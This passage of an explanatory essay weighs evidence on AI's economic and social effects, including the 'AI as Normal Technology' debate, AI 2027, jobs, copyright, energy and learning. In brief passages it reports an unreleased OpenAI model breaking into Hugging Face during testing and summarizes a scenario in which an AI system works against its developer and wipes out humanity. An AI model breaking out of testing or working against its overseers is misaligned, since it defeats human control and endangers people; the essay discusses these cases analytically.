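Forecasts with dates are better still. The executives' predictions run to about the end of 2028, and Yotzov and colleagues plan to repeat their questions twice a year. Korinek and colleagues' scenarios differ enormously by 2030, but almost all of the difference appears after 2027. If AI just needs time, TFP growth should rise visibly by the end of the decade, and the absence of such a rise would be evidence against the larger estimates.

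National figures for 2026 can't show which side is right. Acemoglu predicts an effect too small to ever be visible in them, since productivity growth changed by 1.5 points between the last two quarters alone. The lack of an obvious AI boom is therefore consistent with his estimate, but one would also expect it in the early years of a much larger change.

### Jobs

Employment figures could reveal AI's effects sooner, because an employer can stop hiring long before it has reorganized. The evidence so far points to small effects overall and larger ones in a few groups. Yotzov and colleagues summarize three of the main studies:

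- Brynjolfsson and colleagues used American payroll records. They estimated in 2025 that generative AI had reduced the relative employment of people aged 22 to 25 by 16 percent in the occupations most exposed to it.
- Humlum and Vestergaard found almost no effect of chatbots on pay or employment in Denmark as of 2024.
- Teutloff and colleagues found that ChatGPT reduced demand for freelance writing and translation by 20 to 50 percent, while demand for freelance machine-learning programmers rose by 24 percent.

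The American and Danish results can both be right. Young people in the most exposed jobs are a small part of the workforce, so a sharp fall in their employment could hardly change a national average. Brynjolfsson and colleagues also accounted for how well each firm was doing, so troubled employers that cut all kinds of staff can't explain the drop. Causes that affect junior staff in the same occupations, such as a general slump in the hiring of new programmers, are harder to rule out. Anthropic cites the study and a 2026 one by Massenkoff and McCrory as evidence that entry-level workers in exposed occupations have had weaker employment growth.

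Beginners are also the people one would expect AI to affect first. When Yotzov and colleagues asked British firms how they would reduce their staff, the answers implied that about two-thirds of the reduction would come from hiring fewer people. This mainly hurts applicants, because existing employees keep their jobs. It also fits the American labor market of late 2026, where hiring is weak but layoffs are low, according to Marketplace. However, a slow labor market can have many other causes, and most executives in Yotzov and colleagues' survey said AI had not yet changed the size of their workforce.

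Those answers are a reason to doubt employers who blame large layoffs on AI. Some of them may be right about their own firms. But a chief executive who has hired too many people or lost customers would much rather tell investors that AI has made the company efficient, and nobody can tell from the announcement alone which explanation is true. If AI has replaced the staff, the company should be able to do the same work without them, and without hiring contractors a few months later.

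Employees are more hopeful than executives about AI's effect on jobs. In a parallel survey of about 3,000 American workers, the average respondent expected AI to increase employment at their firm by 0.5 percent over three years, while American executives expected to cut it by 1.2 percent.

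## Is AI a normal technology?

The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in their April 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology* that AI can be very capable and still take decades to change the economy. They use "normal" to mean comparable to electricity or the internet.

Narayanan and Kapoor intend the statement "AI is normal technology" as a description, a prediction and a prescription. They describe current AI as a tool, not a humanlike mind. They predict that its economic and social effects will build up over decades. They recommend treating it as something people can and should keep under control, which they think requires neither drastic policies nor scientific breakthroughs. They present the prediction as the median outcome and give no probabilities for it.

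Many readers of "AI as Normal Technology" took "normal" to mean minor. Narayanan and Kapoor replied in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) that powerful technologies tend to have social effects that nobody foresees. They would have called the essay "AI as Technology" if that had made clear that they were arguing against people who treat AI as an exception to history. They say they expect larger effects on work than most economists do.

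### The stages from invention to diffusion

Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish between invention, which produces new AI methods, innovation, which turns the methods into products, and diffusion, in which people and organizations widely adopt the products. In an example from a reviewer for the online law journal Jotwell, a new language model is an invention, a legal research tool built on it is an innovation, and diffusion happens when large numbers of law firms adopt the tool.

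This table follows Narayanan's slides for a World Bank talk, which divide diffusion into early adoption and later adaptation:

| Stage | Example | How to measure it | What slows it down |
|---|---|---|---|
| Methods | Language models | Benchmarks | Researchers crowd around popular ideas |
| Products | An AI code editor | Trials with and without the product | Capable systems are often unreliable |
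| Early adoption | People making simple apps with AI | Surveys | Learning takes time, and mistakes can be dangerous |
| Adaptation | Extreme personalization | Economic indicators | Organizations, laws and norms have to change |

Progress at one stage doesn't automatically carry over to the next. GPT-4 reportedly scored in the top 10 percent on the American bar exam, but lawyers don't spend their days answering exam questions. The exam also rewards recalling and applying information, which is what language models do best.

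The main obstacle at the product stage is unreliability, or what Narayanan and Kapoor call the capability-reliability gap. AlphaZero could learn chess in a few hours by playing against itself because losing a game harms no one. Self-driving cars took more than two decades because practice on real roads puts people at risk, so developers could expand it only slowly. In Asterisk's *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, a debate with Ajeya Cotra, Narayanan says agents that write research reports are more useful than agents that shop, since a report involves no costly action in the real world.

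Narayanan and Kapoor expect adoption to stay slow where mistakes can do serious harm. They had earlier listed about 50 ways organizations use machine learning to make decisions about people, such as predicting who will commit a crime. Most relied on decades-old statistical methods. Newer methods are harder to check. For example, a tool for predicting sepsis from the health software company Epic did well in internal tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. One clue it had learned to use was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, a treatment for sepsis.

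Most of this evidence is about older AI that institutions had to buy and approve, so it applies less well to chatbots, which a doctor or lawyer can open in a browser without asking anyone.

Adaptation takes longest, as it did with the electric motor. Much of an organization's knowledge is unwritten, so developers may have to adapt an AI product separately to each industry, or even each company.

### Who stays in control

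Many warnings about AI assume that a sufficiently intelligent system would escape human control. Narayanan and Kapoor think the important question is about power, the ability to change one's surroundings. People today have much the same brains as their distant ancestors but are far more powerful because they have more knowledge and better tools. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that AI's capabilities will probably keep increasing indefinitely. They want to stop those capabilities from turning into power, whereas much safety research tries to ensure that even a very powerful system has the right goals.

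Most of the controls that "AI as Normal Technology" suggests come from ordinary engineering. An operator can give an agent access only to the files it needs, make its actions reversible, and install a circuit breaker that stops it when it crosses a safety threshold. The paper predicts that specifying and supervising AI's work will make up a growing share of human jobs, much as factory workers moved from manual labor to running machines.

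Narayanan and Kapoor expect companies to keep AI under control mainly out of self-interest, because poorly controlled AI makes too many costly mistakes. Waymo, which has a reputation for caution, leads the self-driving industry, while Uber had to sell its self-driving unit and regulators revoked the license of another rival, Cruise. They also expect dangerous systems to fail early trials. If a robot told to fetch paper clips as quickly as possible tried to steal them, its owner would shut it down long before trusting it with anything important.

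Events in 2026 have exposed a weakness in this argument, which assumes that serious harm comes after deployment, so that low-stakes trials offer protection. The OpenAI model that broke into Hugging Face in July was unreleased and was being tested at the time. Narayanan and Kapoor regard deception by AI as an engineering problem that developers can tackle with better testing and with other AI systems that detect it. They may still be right, and the break-in was far from a catastrophe. But given the break-in and the accounts from inside the labs, the 2025 guide's statement that control "doesn't even seem particularly hard" looks much too confident.

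### What would count against the thesis

Narayanan and Kapoor make the testable prediction that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, or at persuading people to act against their own interests. Computers are far better than people at chess because the game rewards fast calculation, but Narayanan and Kapoor think few important tasks are like that. They argue that much of the error in forecasting is unavoidable because events are partly random, and that good human teams are already close to the limit of accuracy.

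By the summer of 2026, AI systems were roughly as accurate as professional forecasters. That doesn't refute the prediction, but a little more progress would. The result also depends on which tools the human teams may use. The original essay allowed them "simple automated tools", while the guide adds that advances in AI could improve both sides' performance. If the human team can consult the best AI forecaster, it can always do as well by copying the AI's answers, so the prediction can hardly fail.

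Persuasion is harder to test because experiments rarely ask people to give up much. In one evaluation that Narayanan and Kapoor discuss, participants only had to say whether they believed a claim or give a £20 bonus to charity. An AI's success at persuading people in such tests doesn't show that it could talk them into seriously harming themselves.

Rapid adoption of AI in high-stakes work would also count against the thesis, especially if it happened before regulators could react. A laboratory breakthrough would not, because Narayanan and Kapoor predict slow effects even if capabilities advance quickly. By their reasoning, the proof of the Riemann hypothesis is not evidence against the thesis, and the disappointing release of GPT-5 in 2025 was not evidence for it, although the release brought their essay many new readers.

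This is consistent, but it makes their view compatible with a very wide range of futures. They admit that many readers find its core claim, that AI's benefits and risks arise when people deploy it, "almost tautological". Their claim that AI's effects will take decades is much easier to prove wrong.

### The contrast with "AI 2027"

Two weeks before the essay appeared, the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, the blogger Scott Alexander and three co-authors published *AI 2027*, a scenario of much faster change. A fictional American company, OpenBrain, builds AI systems to speed up its own research. During 2027 its AI overtakes the best human programmers, then the best human AI researchers, and each generation helps to design the next. China steals one of the models, and neither country wants to fall behind.

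Late in the year, OpenBrain finds signs that its newest system is working against it. The scenario then splits into two endings. In one, the company carries on, and AI eventually wipes out humanity. In the other, it slows down and builds a safer system, which leaves a small group of people with enormous power.

Many readers have looked for a position halfway between this scenario and the normal-technology view. Narayanan and Kapoor think it is hard to find one, because the two sides disagree about causes as well as dates. Someone who moves the forecast for superintelligence from 2027 to 2040 still assumes that a sufficiently intelligent system can overcome the obstacles that slowed earlier technologies. The normal-technology view already allows for fast research with slow effects, so that combination is not a compromise either. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that if they are wrong, they will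 probably be wrong "wholesale".

The two sides also disagree about what a forecast should contain. When the AI 2027 team asked what 2027 would look like, Narayanan and Kapoor answered that it would be much like 2025. They declined to describe 2035 or 2045, because they think the outcome depends on choices people have yet to make.

The disagreement matters for policy too. Restricting powerful AI to a few companies might help contain a superintelligence, but it would concentrate power, which Narayanan and Kapoor consider the more serious danger. The two were nevertheless working with the scenario's writers on a joint statement of what both sides agree on.

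### Could AI remove its own bottlenecks?

Alexander replied to the essay in *AI as Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, on the blog of the AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario. His main concern is recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds a better model, which then builds a better one still. If this works, capabilities could jump too quickly for institutions to adjust.

Narayanan and Kapoor answer that AI can't remove obstacles in the outside world by improving its own design. Even a brilliant model would have to wait for the results of a drug trial, and society should limit how fast it can experiment on people. American air traffic control still uses technology from the middle of the 20th century despite its obvious drawbacks, so inventing a better tool doesn't guarantee that people will adopt it. Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that self-improvement is near, partly because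 AI researchers tend to crowd around fashionable ideas and neglected neural networks for decades.

Some obstacles may be easier to overcome than this suggests. One of Alexander's arguments, as a reader of the AI Futures Project blog summarized it, is that teenagers learn to drive within hours because they need so little data. An AI that learned as efficiently would not need two decades on the road. Teenagers have had years of practice in seeing and moving before their first lesson, but future models may also have had a lot of relevant training. And when the software company that He and colleagues studied ran short of human reviewers, it let AI do more of the reviewing. The case for slow change is therefore stronger for medicine or air traffic control than for office work that a firm can reorganize on its own.

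Alexander also sees no reason to think that human forecasting is close to the best possible, since evolution never selected for accurate forecasts. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that AI has to beat trained teams with good data and tools, not unaided brains.

Chess is a difficult case for that reply, because a human working with a chess computer can now do little better than defer to it. Narayanan and Kapoor treat chess as a special case because speed is decisive. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis is harder to explain by speed, because mathematicians had plenty of time to work on it. However, a person and an AI proved it together, which is the kind of partnership Narayanan and Kapoor expect.

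### Is adoption already fast?

Enthusiasts often point out that ChatGPT reached 100 million users in about two months. A year later, it had apparently reached only 200 million. Narayanan and Kapoor object to the usual comparisons with the growth of social networks, which are of little use until one's friends join, and of Netflix, which required a subscription. They also argue that deployment, which makes a product available, differs from diffusion, which depends on how much people use it and what for.

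Their figures support the distinction. About 40 percent of American adults used generative AI in August 2024, but it accounted for only 0.5 to 3.5 percent of working hours. Almost a year after reasoning models arrived in ChatGPT, fewer than 1 percent of users tried one on any given day. Most doctors in an American Medical Association survey used AI, but this included transcribing dictated notes. Only 12 percent had asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis, up from 11 percent a year earlier.

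These figures are now old, and newer evidence is mixed. The light use of AI that executives reported to Yotzov and colleagues fits slow diffusion. But revenue from customers who pay by use is a better measure than the number of users of how intensively people use AI. Anthropic's revenue, which comes mostly from such customers, has grown very fast, as has AI spending at the software company that He and colleagues studied. An estimate of "decades" already looks too slow for programming, though none of this shows that hospitals or courts will change quickly.

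### Slow adoption and fast attacks

The journalist Derek Thompson accepted the economic half of the thesis in May 2026. In *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, Thompson noted that growth was average, unemployment was below 5 percent, and employment and wages were rising even for radiologists, whose jobs had seemed vulnerable. But he worried about AI self-improvement, which Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, gave a 60 percent chance of arriving by 2028. He also argued that AI's unexpected abilities, such as in hacking and biology, could force governments to ban companies from selling some products.

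In a reply published the same month, Kapoor and Narayanan say that slow diffusion does not protect against misuse, because a criminal can start using AI at once even though a company may need years to reorganize around it. Their case for optimism about misuse depends on defenders gaining more from AI than attackers do. A model writing a persuasive email lacks the information to distinguish a marketer from a swindler, so Kapoor and Narayanan trust spam filters and secure browsers more than training models to refuse.

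Kapoor and Narayanan consider restrictions on releasing models a poor substitute for defenses against attacks. Governments could limit the spread of nuclear weapons partly because enriched uranium is hard to obtain. AI has no equivalent bottleneck, and rival countries can match the best models within months. Kapoor and Narayanan would rather invest in resilience, meaning society's ability to withstand and recover from attacks. They warn that governments that neglect resilience may be forced into harsher and less effective measures later.

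### Self-improvement and the 2026 revisions

Narayanan and Kapoor's emphasis has shifted most on self-improving AI. In the original essay, they thought AI research would probably be automated gradually. In the guide, five months later, they wrote that their framework would hold even if AI improved itself, but admitted in a footnote that they were more likely to be wrong in that case.

By July 2026 this exception had become part of the main claim. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, a keynote at the machine-learning conference ICML in Seoul, Narayanan (2026) called the framework correct and useful "unless and until there is some future discontinuity", such as one caused by self-improvement. He took that possibility seriously but was "not particularly losing sleep over it", because he thought no lab milestone would suddenly put everyone out of work. He said jobs would change radically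 and advised people to build skills that complement AI instead of rushing to get rich before their skills lose value.

The exception narrows the disagreement with *AI 2027* to whether a discontinuity is coming, as Kokotajlo and Alexander argue. A framework that applies until one arrives can't show that they are wrong, so Narayanan and Kapoor still need their separate argument about obstacles in the outside world.

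In November they launched a nonprofit research group, the Societal Transformation and AI Bottlenecks Lab (STABL), with Rishi Bommasani. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, give four theses:

- Advanced AI is a transformative general-purpose technology that could bring broad benefits.
- The speed of human and organizational change will limit the pace of transformation more than progress in AI's capabilities will.
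- Existing institutions are an important source of stability but need serious reform.
- Society needs many defenses against AI's risks. Alignment, the effort to make AI act as people intend, is only one of them, and resilience should become central.

The theses give reform more prominence than the original essay did. For example, if clinical trials delay new drugs, Kapoor and colleagues want to know whether trials could safely be faster. The more such reforms succeed, the sooner AI's effects will arrive, which could make their own prediction of slow change less accurate.

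STABL also plans to track progress towards self-improvement. Most tests of self-improvement use tasks with answers that are easy to check, where AI has improved fastest. When the researchers had AI agents do open-ended research, expert reviewers rejected the agents' papers. This is good evidence that those agents could not replace AI researchers. But if agents already help researchers as much as Kwa estimates, progress can speed up before agents write good papers on their own.

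Vendors' demonstrations are harder to interpret. In May, Google announced that a team of agents had built an operating system from a single prompt for about $900. Kapoor, Narayanan and three colleagues pointed out that the prompt was thousands of lines long and that Google had released neither the prompt nor the code. They still counted the project as further evidence that agents can work for very long periods without getting stuck.

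### Karpathy on AI as a continuation of computing

Andrej Karpathy, an OpenAI co-founder, expects similarly gradual change. In an autumn 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he described AI as an extension of computing. Programmers have always built tools that speed up programming, such as compilers, which translate readable code into machine instructions. Karpathy sees AI as the latest such tool and said that in this sense "we're in an intelligence explosion already and have been for decades."

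Karpathy also argues that neither computers nor the iPhone produced a visible jump in GDP, because they spread so gradually, and he expects the same of AI. He still thinks AI will be useful enough to create demand for the data centers that companies are building. He overstates the point about GDP, given the productivity boom that eventually eased Solow's paradox.

His history of compilers shows that tools can help build better tools for decades without an abrupt break. But people still did the research, and their speed limited the whole process. *AI 2027* is about what happens when AI no longer needs those people, which we can't infer from that history.

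### Watters and Vinsel

Audrey Watters, who writes about education technology, thinks "normal" is too kind a word. In her talk *Refusing "Normal Technology"* (Watters, 2026), she asks what changed after Narayanan and Kapoor's 2024 book, *AI Snake Oil*. She denies that AI now works as advertised, and suggests that people may just have become used to the deception.

Watters also objects that calling AI normal presents it as part of inevitable progress. She draws on the historian David Noble's study of automation in postwar America. Noble argued that engineers are not independent agents of progress, because they have to satisfy the companies and government agencies that make their work possible. She therefore sees AI as a matter of power, and thinks people are free to refuse it.

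Some of these criticisms don't apply to Narayanan and Kapoor, who explicitly reject the idea that technology determines its own future. Their book mostly criticized AI that predicts people's behavior, and when it came out they said they considered generative AI useful to almost every knowledge worker. AI's recent record in mathematics and programming also makes it hard to dismiss the whole technology as snake oil.

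But Watters is right that their framework leaves little room for refusing AI. Narayanan's World Bank slides advise governments to promote diffusion. Kapoor and colleagues write that preserving the status quo for its own sake "stands in the way of technology-enabled societal progress". A school can't decide whether to use AI at all from research on how fast technologies spread, because the decision depends on what education is for.

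Lee Vinsel, who wrote the essay on criti-hype, is more comfortable with the word "normal". In *GenAI as Normal Technology Adoption* (Vinsel, 2026), remarks to a conference of historians in November, he calls the way people are adopting generative AI "totally normal, and boring even". Drawing on decades of sociology, he describes adoption as a process of spreading information and learning. A few early adopters show others what a tool can do, and most people wait until its usefulness is obvious. Hype encourages people to experiment, but they trust their own experience more and stop using what doesn't help them. Vinsel, who says he is slow to take up new technology, thinks historians already know that AI is useful for their research.

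This general account of adoption includes no new figures, so it can't show how quickly AI is spreading. It also fits voluntary use best. Vinsel accepts that when managers order their staff to use a tool, as at the company that He and colleagues studied, it is the managers who decide to adopt it. Employees under orders can't easily give up a tool that doesn't help them, so high usage at such a company is weaker evidence that they find it useful.

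## Is AI good for society, apart from the money?

People whose managers make them use AI may experience it very differently from people who choose it. The writer Cory Doctorow bases a critique of AI on that difference. He could accept that AI will make money and still think it does more harm than good, and so could many of the artists, teachers and neighbors of data centers who complain about it.

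### The reverse centaur

In automation theory, a centaur is a person helped by a machine, such as the driver of a car. In a December 2025 lecture, *The Reverse Centaur’s Guide to Criticizing AI*, Doctorow describes the opposite, a person who helps a machine. His example is an Amazon delivery driver. Cameras in the van track the driver's eyes and mouth, and the system reports anyone who misses the quota. Amazon needs the driver only because the van can't steer itself or carry a parcel to the door.

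Doctorow's office example is a summer reading guide that the publisher Hearst put out in 2025, full of books that a chatbot had invented. The freelancer named as its author was mortified. But he had written nearly all of a 64-page supplement, and a journalist who once worked on such lists recalled that each one had taken three interns, an experienced editor and a fact-checking department. *Reverse centaurs are the answer to the AI paradox* concludes that the freelancer's real job was to take the blame for the AI's mistakes, a role that the writer Dan Davies calls an "accountability sink". Doctorow happily uses AI himself. He once had a model transcribe 30 hours of podcasts on his laptop to find a remark he half remembered, but he decided when to use it and checked the result.

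Doctorow's argument about jobs starts from the fact that employers are the ones who buy workplace AI. A hospital could use AI to give its radiologists a second opinion, even if that slowed them from 100 scans a day to 98. Doctorow, who has cancer, would welcome that, but he doubts that anyone is investing hundreds of billions of dollars to make radiology slower and more expensive. In the sales pitch he imagines, the hospital fires nine-tenths of its radiologists, saves $20 million a year and pays half of it to the AI company. The remaining radiologists quickly check the AI's diagnoses and sign them. People are bad at staying alert for rare errors, so the radiologists will miss some, and they will be at fault because they signed.

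For this sale to go through, the employer only has to believe that the AI does the job well. If the employer is wrong, patients bear much of the harm.

Something similar may be happening in programming. At the software company that He and colleagues studied, people checked a shrinking share of the code. But the company had not fired its reviewers, and there is no sign yet that quality has collapsed.

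Doctorow's claim that "AI can't do your job" has become less convincing. It rests on the idea that a language model is only a word-guessing program, which AI's mathematical results in 2026 make very hard to defend. The security writer Daniel Miessler loves the image of the reverse centaur, but in *Thoughts on Doctorow's 'Reverse Centaurs' AI Talk* he says that Doctorow is wrong about what AI can do, and that people who believe Doctorow won't prepare for it. Miessler is right about AI's abilities, but better AI doesn't remove the problem of the person who checks it, because staying alert for errors gets harder as they become rarer.

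### The Swedish mammography trial

Radiology also has some of the best evidence for critics and defenders to argue over. In Swedish breast screening, two radiologists normally read each scan. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial that randomly assigned about 106,000 women to that standard method or to one in which AI decided whether a scan needed one reader or two and helped the readers spot cancers.

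| Outcome | With AI | Without AI | Statistically significant difference? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of cancers detected at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% | Yes (p = 0.031) |
| Share of women without cancer correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% | No (p = 0.88) |
| Cancers that appeared between screenings, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 | No (p = 0.41) |

Detection improved for invasive cancers but not for in-situ cancers, which have not spread into surrounding tissue. The trial's main outcome was interval cancers, shown in the third row. The researchers set out to show that AI was not much worse on this measure, and they did, but they did not show that it was better. Diagnostic Imaging (2026), a trade publication, nevertheless reported that AI "reduced interval cancers" by 12 percent.

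The published rates imply that screening with AI found roughly 75 more cancers, but that only about 11 fewer appeared between screenings. Some of the extra cancers would probably have been found at the next screening, and others might never have caused harm. The trial is therefore strong evidence that AI finds more cancers, but much weaker evidence that it saves lives.

The trial also weakens Doctorow's example. Interim results showed a 44 percent cut in reading work, so a hospital can apparently save labor and find more tumors at once. But radiologists still read every scan, and nobody fired nine-tenths of them. According to AJMC, lead author Jessie Gommers told the press that the time saved could let radiologists do other clinical work and might shorten waiting times. A hospital could equally use it to cut staff, and the trial doesn't show which will happen. The system was also a specialized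 image reader, so its success is weak evidence about the chatbots and agents at the center of the AI boom.

### Copyright

Many writers and artists object that AI companies copied their work without asking or paying, and then used it to build a competitor. The companies rely on fair use, a doctrine in American law that permits some copying without permission. Judges have disagreed about whether it covers training, as a July 2026 summary by the law professor Jorge Contreras (2026) shows:

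- In *Thomson Reuters v. Ross*, about a legal search tool, the judge ruled that the copying was not fair use. An appeals court heard the case in June 2026.
- In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, the judge ruled that training a language model was fair use, but that building a permanent library from pirated books was not.
- In *Kadrey v. Meta*, the judge thought training would usually not be fair use, but ruled for Meta because the authors' lawyers had argued the case poorly.

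Anthropic settled its case for $1.5 billion, the largest known copyright payout in American history, according to The Law Reporters' *AI Copyright Battles Enter Pivotal Year as US Courts Weigh ‘Fair Use’*. That came to about $3,000 a book.

On September 1, the federal government sided with OpenAI against the *New York Times*. In its court filing, the United States (2026) warned that a mistaken ruling would hold back science, and cited an OpenAI model's disproof of a conjecture in geometry. The government wants courts to judge the copying done in training separately from any output that reproduces protected text, as the law firm Lowenstein Sandler explains. The distinction is sensible legally, but it doesn't answer the artists' economic complaint, because an illustrator can lose commissions to an image generator that doesn't reproduce any of their pictures.

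Doctorow sympathizes with that complaint but opposes a new right to control AI training. A handful of publishers, studios and record labels buy most creative work, and he expects them to make artists sign over the new right. He compares this to giving a bullied child more lunch money, which the bullies will take. He prefers the US Copyright Office's position that works made by AI alone get no copyright, because a studio that wants to own its film then has to pay people to make it. He also wants workers across an industry to be able to bargain together, as Hollywood's screenwriters do. His argument is convincing for artists who have little choice about their contracts, but weaker for authors who keep their rights, some of whom will get money from Anthropic.

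### Low-quality output

People now use "slop" for the mass of careless text and images that AI makes easy to produce. Most evidence about it is anecdotal, but arXiv, the largest site for research papers that have not yet been peer reviewed, publishes its submission counts. It received 9,869 submissions in September 2016, 20,569 in September 2024 and 40,363 in September 2026, according to *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (Boboris, 2026). Annual growth rose from about 10 percent over the first period to about 40 percent over the second. The September 2026 submissions also generated almost 9,000 support tickets for staff and volunteer moderators.

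On October 1, arXiv limited everyone to two submissions a month. It had already tightened its rules several times within a year, and had introduced a one-year ban for researchers who submit slop. Gault (2026) reported that moderators were seeing more "thin papers of narrow scope" and more single studies split into several papers. Thomas Dietterich, who chairs arXiv's editorial advisory council, said that a fairly small proportion of authors took up much of the moderators' time, so good papers could wait for days or weeks.

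Submissions rose again in October, to a record 42,152, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026). But October is a day longer than September, and the daily average rose by only about 1 percent. One month is too short a period to judge the cap, and because it limits submissions per person, it can't do much about growth in the number of people submitting.

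These totals measure volume, and some of the extra papers are surely good. The scientist Prachee Avasthi (2026) objects that arXiv is setting the pace of science by how much time its volunteers have, just when researchers with AI can get from a question to a result in days. (She disclosed at the top of her post that Claude had organized it from her complaints.) Her criticism has force, since even rejected papers count towards the limit. But AI has made papers much quicker to write, while a reader still needs as long to check one as before. The researchers who benefit leave much of the extra checking to volunteers.

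### Electricity and water

Some of the best-known figures for AI's resource use were badly wrong. Critics often repeated an estimate that a question to ChatGPT takes about 3 watt-hours of electricity. Epoch AI recalculated this in early 2025 and got about 0.3 watt-hours for a typical question. Google later reported 0.24 watt-hours and about five drops of water for the median text request to Gemini. Those numbers leave out training and cover only short exchanges, and an agent that works for hours uses far more.

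In her 2025 book *Empire of AI*, the journalist Karen Hao wrote that a data center Google planned in Chile could use more than a thousand times as much water as the local population. The blogger Andy Masley noticed that this couldn't be right. Hao had read the figure for the town's consumption as liters when it was in cubic meters, which made the comparison a thousand times too high. She published a correction.

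Corrections like these should reassure anyone who feels guilty about asking a chatbot a question, but they are less relevant to total electricity use. The International Energy Agency estimated that data centers of all kinds used about 1.5 percent of the world's electricity in 2024, and expected the share to reach almost 3 percent by 2030. In the United States, Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory estimated the share at 4.4 percent in 2023 and forecast 6.7 to 12 percent by 2028.

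A $15 billion data center campus planned for OpenAI and Oracle in Port Washington, Wisconsin, would need an estimated 3.5 gigawatts, according to Ballotpedia. If it drew that much all year, it would use considerably more electricity than all the homes in the state. Residents' bills may not rise if the data center covers the full cost of the new power stations and lines. But if the utility spreads that cost over all its customers, they pay for a service that mostly benefits people elsewhere.

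#### The votes of November 3, 2026

On November 3, voters in 10 states decided 41 local measures on data centers. They chose restrictions or bans in all but one, according to *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states* (Trapnell, 2026). The exception was in Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected extra reviews for industrial projects. Ohio had 21 of the measures. Four of its communities banned data centers that use more than 25 megawatts, which is less than a hundredth of the Port Washington project's power demand, and five others banned data centers outright. Voters in one Wisconsin community gave themselves a veto over any development that costs more than $450 million.

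Electricity costs and local control were prominent concerns in votes on data centers, according to *Data centers were on the ballot, and voters sent unmistakable message* (Betz, 2026). *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (Mahoney, 2026) also cites pollution, and notes that Black environmental organizers had been fighting over these issues for years. Supporters answer that data centers bring growth and tax revenue to stagnant regions (Fortune, 2025).

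Such a lopsided result is hard to dismiss, and it had a precedent. In June, 88 percent of voters in Monterey Park, California, had backed a permanent ban, according to Fox Business' *California city votes to permanently ban data centers in first-of-its-kind measure*. But measures tend to reach the ballot in places where opponents have already organized, and some of November's were only advisory. Voters were also deciding about data centers, which a town can refuse while its residents keep using AI that runs elsewhere.

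### Learning

A student who gets AI to write an essay may learn nothing from it. Hamsa Bastani and colleagues tested how AI affects learning in an experiment with nearly 1,000 high school students in Turkey, published in 2025. Students who practiced mathematics with an ordinary chatbot solved 48 percent more of the problems correctly than students without one. When they later took an exam without AI, they scored 17 percent lower than students who had never had it, and they didn't realize they had learned less. Another group used a version that gave hints instead of answers, with the hints written with teachers' help. That group solved 127 percent more practice problems correctly than the control group and did about as well on the exam.

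Adults can have the same problem. In a 2026 experiment published by Anthropic, Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin asked 52 programmers to learn an unfamiliar set of coding tools. Those with AI averaged 50 percent on a quiz afterwards, compared with 67 percent for those without. The AI group was not significantly faster. People who asked the AI to explain things tended to score higher than those who just had it write the code. Anthropic sells AI to programmers, so it had little reason to want this result.

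AI can also teach very well. Greg Kestin and colleagues at Harvard gave 194 physics students one lesson from a carefully designed AI tutor and another in a well-taught class. The students learned more than twice as much from the tutor, in less time. But the tests came straight after the lessons, so they didn't measure how much the students remembered months later.

The tool's design and the student's reason for using it seem to matter more than whether AI is present. Unfortunately, most students have the ordinary chatbot at home, which will give them the answer if they ask. Matthew Sag, a law professor at Emory University, argues that AI has made every assessment except a supervised exam "essentially worthless" as a measure of learning. That is one teacher's opinion and may be too sweeping, but schools that rely on homework grades could easily miss the kind of loss Bastani and colleagues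 found.

### Why the two sides count different things

Economists who defend AI often start with its value to users. Avinash Collis and Erik Brynjolfsson asked Americans how much they would want to be paid to give up generative AI for a month. The average was $98, from which they estimated a benefit of $97 billion in 2024. Almost none of this appears in GDP because most people used free versions, but by this measure AI was already doing a great deal of good before it had made anyone a profit.

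The estimate leaves out anyone who loses from other people's use of AI, such as an illustrator with fewer commissions or a moderator with more papers to read. The people who gain usually don't compensate them, which matters to critics who care about distribution. Students who use AI to avoid learning might also ask a high price to give it up.

Other critics care most about power. In *Cory Doctorow Is Making Peace with AI*, Jane sees the main danger as large technology companies' concentrated power and their use of AI to turn workers into tools for machines. Greater benefits for users don't answer this objection, because a very useful product can make people more dependent on the company that controls it. But these critics seldom say how large a benefit would outweigh the loss of control, which weakens their case. Someone whose cancer was detected by AI, for example, might reasonably think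 a fairly small benefit is enough.

Public opinion is just as mixed. In a Pew Research Center survey from June 2025, 50 percent of American adults were more concerned than excited about AI's growing role in daily life, and only 10 percent were more excited than concerned. Yet 73 percent were willing to let AI help them at least a little with everyday tasks. Views on data centers are closer to the votes. Only 44 percent of Americans would have welcomed one nearby in September 2025, according to Fortune. In an October 2026 poll that Trapnell cites, 71 percent of Ohioans favored a temporary ban on new ones.

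## What would make the AI boom a bubble?

A person can have high hopes for AI and still think AI companies' shares are overpriced. Jeff Bezos of Amazon, Sundar Pichai of Google and Jamie Dimon of the bank JPMorgan Chase are optimistic about the technology but have acknowledged a bubble, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *When it all comes crashing down* (2025). Whether prices are too high depends on future earnings, which nobody knows yet, so economists disagree about how to recognize a bubble, and a few doubt that the term is useful.

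### What economists mean by a bubble

Eugene Fama and Robert Shiller shared the 2013 Nobel prize in economics, although they hold nearly opposite views on bubbles. Fama argues that share prices already reflect what investors know. *Bubbles for Fama* (Greenwood, Shleifer and You, 2018) quotes his definition of a bubble as an "irrational strong price increase that implies a predictable strong decline". Most of the dispute is about the word "predictable". In Fama's view, if investors could tell that prices were about to collapse, they would sell at once, and prices would never get so high.

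In a radio report that WNIN (2013) republished, Fama complained that after each crash the media finds somebody who predicted it, and nobody checks whether that person was just lucky. He said he would be convinced if Shiller could predict the next ten bubbles. Shiller replied that he probably could if he lived long enough.

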